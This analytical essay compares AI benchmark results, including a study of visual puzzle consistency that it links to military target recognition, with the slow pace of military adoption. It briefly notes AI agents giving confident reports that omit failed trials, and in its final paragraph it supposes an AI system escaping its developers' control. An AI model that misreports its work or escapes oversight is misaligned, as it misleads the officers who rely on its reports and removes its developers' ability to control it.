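The test covers one problem and very few attempts, so the 15% is a rough figure. Owen and Bye themselves stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. The result is compatible with METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of some research at Anthropic, because people there still chose the problems and checked the answers. It is evidence against forecasts that companies will soon stop needing people for that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

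Defence officials have a more immediate reason to care about the inflated reports. An officer who asks an AI agent to compare two jamming techniques may receive a confident account that omits the failed trials, and checking that account properly could take as long as doing the comparison.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on something much simpler: short puzzles that at least one leading model had got wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They kept only puzzles that at least three of four people could solve without tools, usually in about a minute. They then added three close variants of each, making 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. Eighteen models each answered every question six times.

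Most benchmarks report the share of single attempts that succeed. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right four times out of four on the same question. If it got $c$ of its six answers right, that chance is

$$\frac{c}{6} \times \frac{c-1}{5} \times \frac{c-2}{4} \times \frac{c-3}{3}$$

A model that gets one answer in six wrong scores 83% on a single try but only 33% on four. To pass a family of four questions, it has to answer each one correctly four times, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

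| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Right all 16 times, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The top five models scored 96–98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

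These results do not show that people are more reliable. The people who tried the original puzzles averaged 90.8%, below the best models. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time ($0.908^{16} \approx 0.21$). The researchers also picked questions that made models fail, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Vision scores are rising quickly, as the pairs of older and newer models in the table show.

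### Why this matters for recognizing targets

A person who chooses targets from images has to answer much the same questions as those on the exam, such as how many launchers are under the trees, whether a truck is in front of a clinic or behind it, and whether a partly hidden shape belongs to one vehicle or two. Hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the models' failures, and soldiers hide things on purpose. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as an answer that was off by one, and a hurried officer would find such small mistakes hard to notice.

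Giving a model more time to reason, a usual remedy for a doubtful answer, helps much less with images than with calculation. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. An aircraft that circles for longer to give its model more time to reason may therefore gain almost nothing unless it also gets a better view.

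Asking a model the same question again also has limits. The top five models averaged 96.9% on a single try, so if their errors were independent, they would give 16 correct answers in a row about 60% of the time. They did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and asking those questions again produces the same mistake with the same confidence.

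A different company's model is not always an independent check either. 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle. Two drones with software from rival suppliers could therefore select the same wrong target.

Other tests partly support these worries. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Perception errors accounted for 53% of them. The two most common single faults were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%), and mistaking a person's role is among the worst errors a targeting system can make.

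*HumanVQA* (2026) is more reassuring about shared blind spots. Of the 518 items that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. All eleven models correctly answered 18 items that at most half of people got right. People and models make different mistakes, so a team of both can beat either alone, provided the person looks at the picture before seeing the model's answer.

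None of these tests used military sensors. Armed forces often recognize targets with specialized networks trained on infrared or radar images, and these networks may do better or worse than a general-purpose model. The tests also had no enemy trying to fool the models, so in that respect they were easier than war.

### Organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity is, meaning that people absorb it as a tool, however large its effects.

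Kapoor and his two co-authors chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want to preserve existing professions and rules recognize the obstacles but treat them as permanent. Kapoor and his co-authors want more work from people who take both seriously. They have founded a research organization to do this work, so they have a stake in the claim that more of it is needed.

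These experts' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They then ask which parts of a trial could safely go faster. Defence planners could ask the same about weapons testing.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's results fit this, though an invented training method is fairly easy to check. Much military work has no easily checked answer, because nobody can run a campaign twice to see whether another plan would have been better.

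Brooks makes the argument from history in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50. Hype spreads much faster, so people assume the other three will keep up. In 1987 he first watched a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway, and driverless taxis are still a small share of San Francisco's traffic.

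The Pentagon's GenAI.mil reached 1.2 million users about five months after it opened, which does not quite fit the 20-year figure. But Brooks is mainly writing about changing how a headquarters makes decisions, which is harder than opening an account.

### Pilots that do not scale

Radha Iyengar Plumb used to run the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz worked on emerging technology as a Pentagon official. In an August 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they wrote that the Pentagon, like other large organizations, often gets impressive pilot results that fail to scale. They blamed this on treating AI as a research project and on the mistaken belief that the Pentagon must choose between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly. They feared that moving the AI office into the research branch would subject its tools to slower budgeting and administration.

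The demotion did not stop the spread of office software, since GenAI.mil opened about four months later. The warning may still apply to tools that need their own hardware, data connections and budget lines.

In The Cipher Brief, an online publication about national security, the former defence official Aaron Estes wrote that the obstacle to adoption is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". A battlefield tool needs clean data, clear authority, records that investigators can check, and connections to old systems. Many models also run only in the cloud, and an enemy will try to cut the connection. The Army announced Project ARIA in March 2026 partly to develop AI that works without a cloud connection, but the project is at an early stage.

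The Cipher Brief cites estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. If armed forces take years to adopt a model, a lead that short gives little advantage, and the country that adopts faster could overtake the one with better laboratories.

### From capability to fielding

A simple sum connects forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of what units will have:

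$$\text{fielding date} = \text{capability date} + \text{testing} + \text{purchase} + \text{training}$$

Suppose a laboratory first demonstrates a capability in mid-2027. The durations below are illustrative, not measured.

| Case | Testing | Purchase | Training | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | Mid-2033 |
| Slow, but with rapid purchase | 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | Autumn 2030 |
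| Slow, with all three at the same time | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | Mid-2030 |
| Fast | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | End of 2028 |

The slow and fast cases are four and a half years apart, which is nearly the gap between forecasters who expect general AI in 2027 and officials who expect it around 2032. A planner who considers only the capability date therefore ignores about half of the uncertainty.

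The third row shows that the order of the steps can matter as much as their length. Testers can start before the contract is final, and crews can train on an early version. But when the steps overlap, a late test may expose a serious fault after the armed forces have paid for the system and taught people to rely on it.

Slow fielding is a particular problem in AI because models become outdated so quickly. A model from mid-2027 that reached units in mid-2033 would be six years old. Using it would be like relying today on a model from 2020, when the best ones struggled to write a sensible page.

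Few adoption times have been measured, and the measurements rarely use the same start and end points. The best American example comes from Plumb and Horowitz, who describe Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's program to link its command centers. It reached a minimum usable version in 18 months and spread around the world six months later. Adding those two years to mid-2027 gives mid-2029, close to the fast case. But the Pentagon had already been working on the program for several years, so the 18 months probably leave out its slow beginning. Plumb's former office also led the work, so the account is not independent.

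Britain's average of 6.5 years to award a large defence contract is much less encouraging. That is longer than all three steps in the slow case, and it doesn't include delivery. Replicator falls between the two. It delivered hundreds of drones in two years, but most were existing designs.

### Does war shorten every step?

Those who expect faster adoption usually reply that these durations come from peacetime hardware purchases. Commercial software is already on the market, an existing contract can cover a new version, and soldiers may know the product from civilian life. War adds urgency, money and daily evidence of what works. AI itself might also shorten the steps. Plumb and Horowitz expect it to draft contracts in hours instead of the weeks they now take.

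Brooks accepts some of this. He notes that outside events usually delay new technology, but that a bad enough event sometimes speeds it up. His January scorecard contains a good example of the latter, though he uses it for another purpose. Germany fired 3,172 armed V-2 rockets during the last eight months of their use in the Second World War, or about 400 a month. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the most frequently launched modern rocket, had made 582 flights in about 16 years. But Germany had first carried out more than 1,000 test launches, so even a desperate government did not skip testing.

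Ukraine, the modern example, is good evidence that war speeds up fielding, but so far it is poor evidence of how much. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to use AI in autonomous drone operations and adapt it during battle. He gave no durations, and accounts of Ukrainian speed more often describe it in general terms than measure it. A useful measurement would record when software could first follow a marked target in a trial, when a unit asked for it, and when most of that unit's drones had it.

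The reply is most convincing for software that runs on existing networks and advises people, such as a planning assistant, which could plausibly arrive sooner than in the fast case. It is least convincing for a large uncrewed ship, because shipyards are slow and testers cannot shorten a six-month endurance trial to a week.

Adoption times also differ between attackers and defenders. A criminal group can use a new model for hacking almost as soon as the model is capable enough, because it needs no formal test program, contract or training course, and a failed attempt may have no consequences. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would not have to wait for a purchase either. Slow adoption may delay the Pentagon's own autonomous weapons until the 2030s, but it does not protect against a cyberattack in 2027.
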